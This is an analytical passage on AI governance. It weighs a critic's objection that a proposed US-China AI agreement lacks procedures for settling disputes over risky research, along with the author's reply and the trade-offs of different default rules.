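Plan A's critic argues that the plan has no procedure for making this kind of decision. The plan describes in detail how the United States and China would see each other's research and how each could disable the other's chips. Its main example of a dispute is set in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the research is acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other, and China finally agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

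The critic says that a useful agreement should leave the parties less to fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system is supposed to do. Under this one, a government would expose much of its economy to a rival without knowing how the two would settle an ordinary disagreement. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also discouraging, because radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other can see it, while danger from AI research would give no such signal. Governments would have to rely on the opinions of experts who often disagree.

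The plan's author replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly accept a better structure. The author argued that open research and mutual deterrence would significantly improve on the present situation even without formal procedures. That may be true once an agreement exists, but the reply does little to answer the critic's point that governments might refuse to sign an agreement that leaves so much open.

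Negotiators could decide in advance who examines a disputed method, how long the examination may take and whether the research stops in the meantime, even if they don't agree on what is safe. Under a similar rule in MIRI's draft, emergency changes to the compute limits expire unless the United States and China both agree to keep them.

Any such default favours someone. If disputed research must stop until both governments approve it, either government can block a discovery that would help the other. If the research may continue, a company could finish the run before the experts report. A state that expects to fall behind will probably prefer the first rule, and the leading state will probably prefer the second, however dangerous each thinks the research is.
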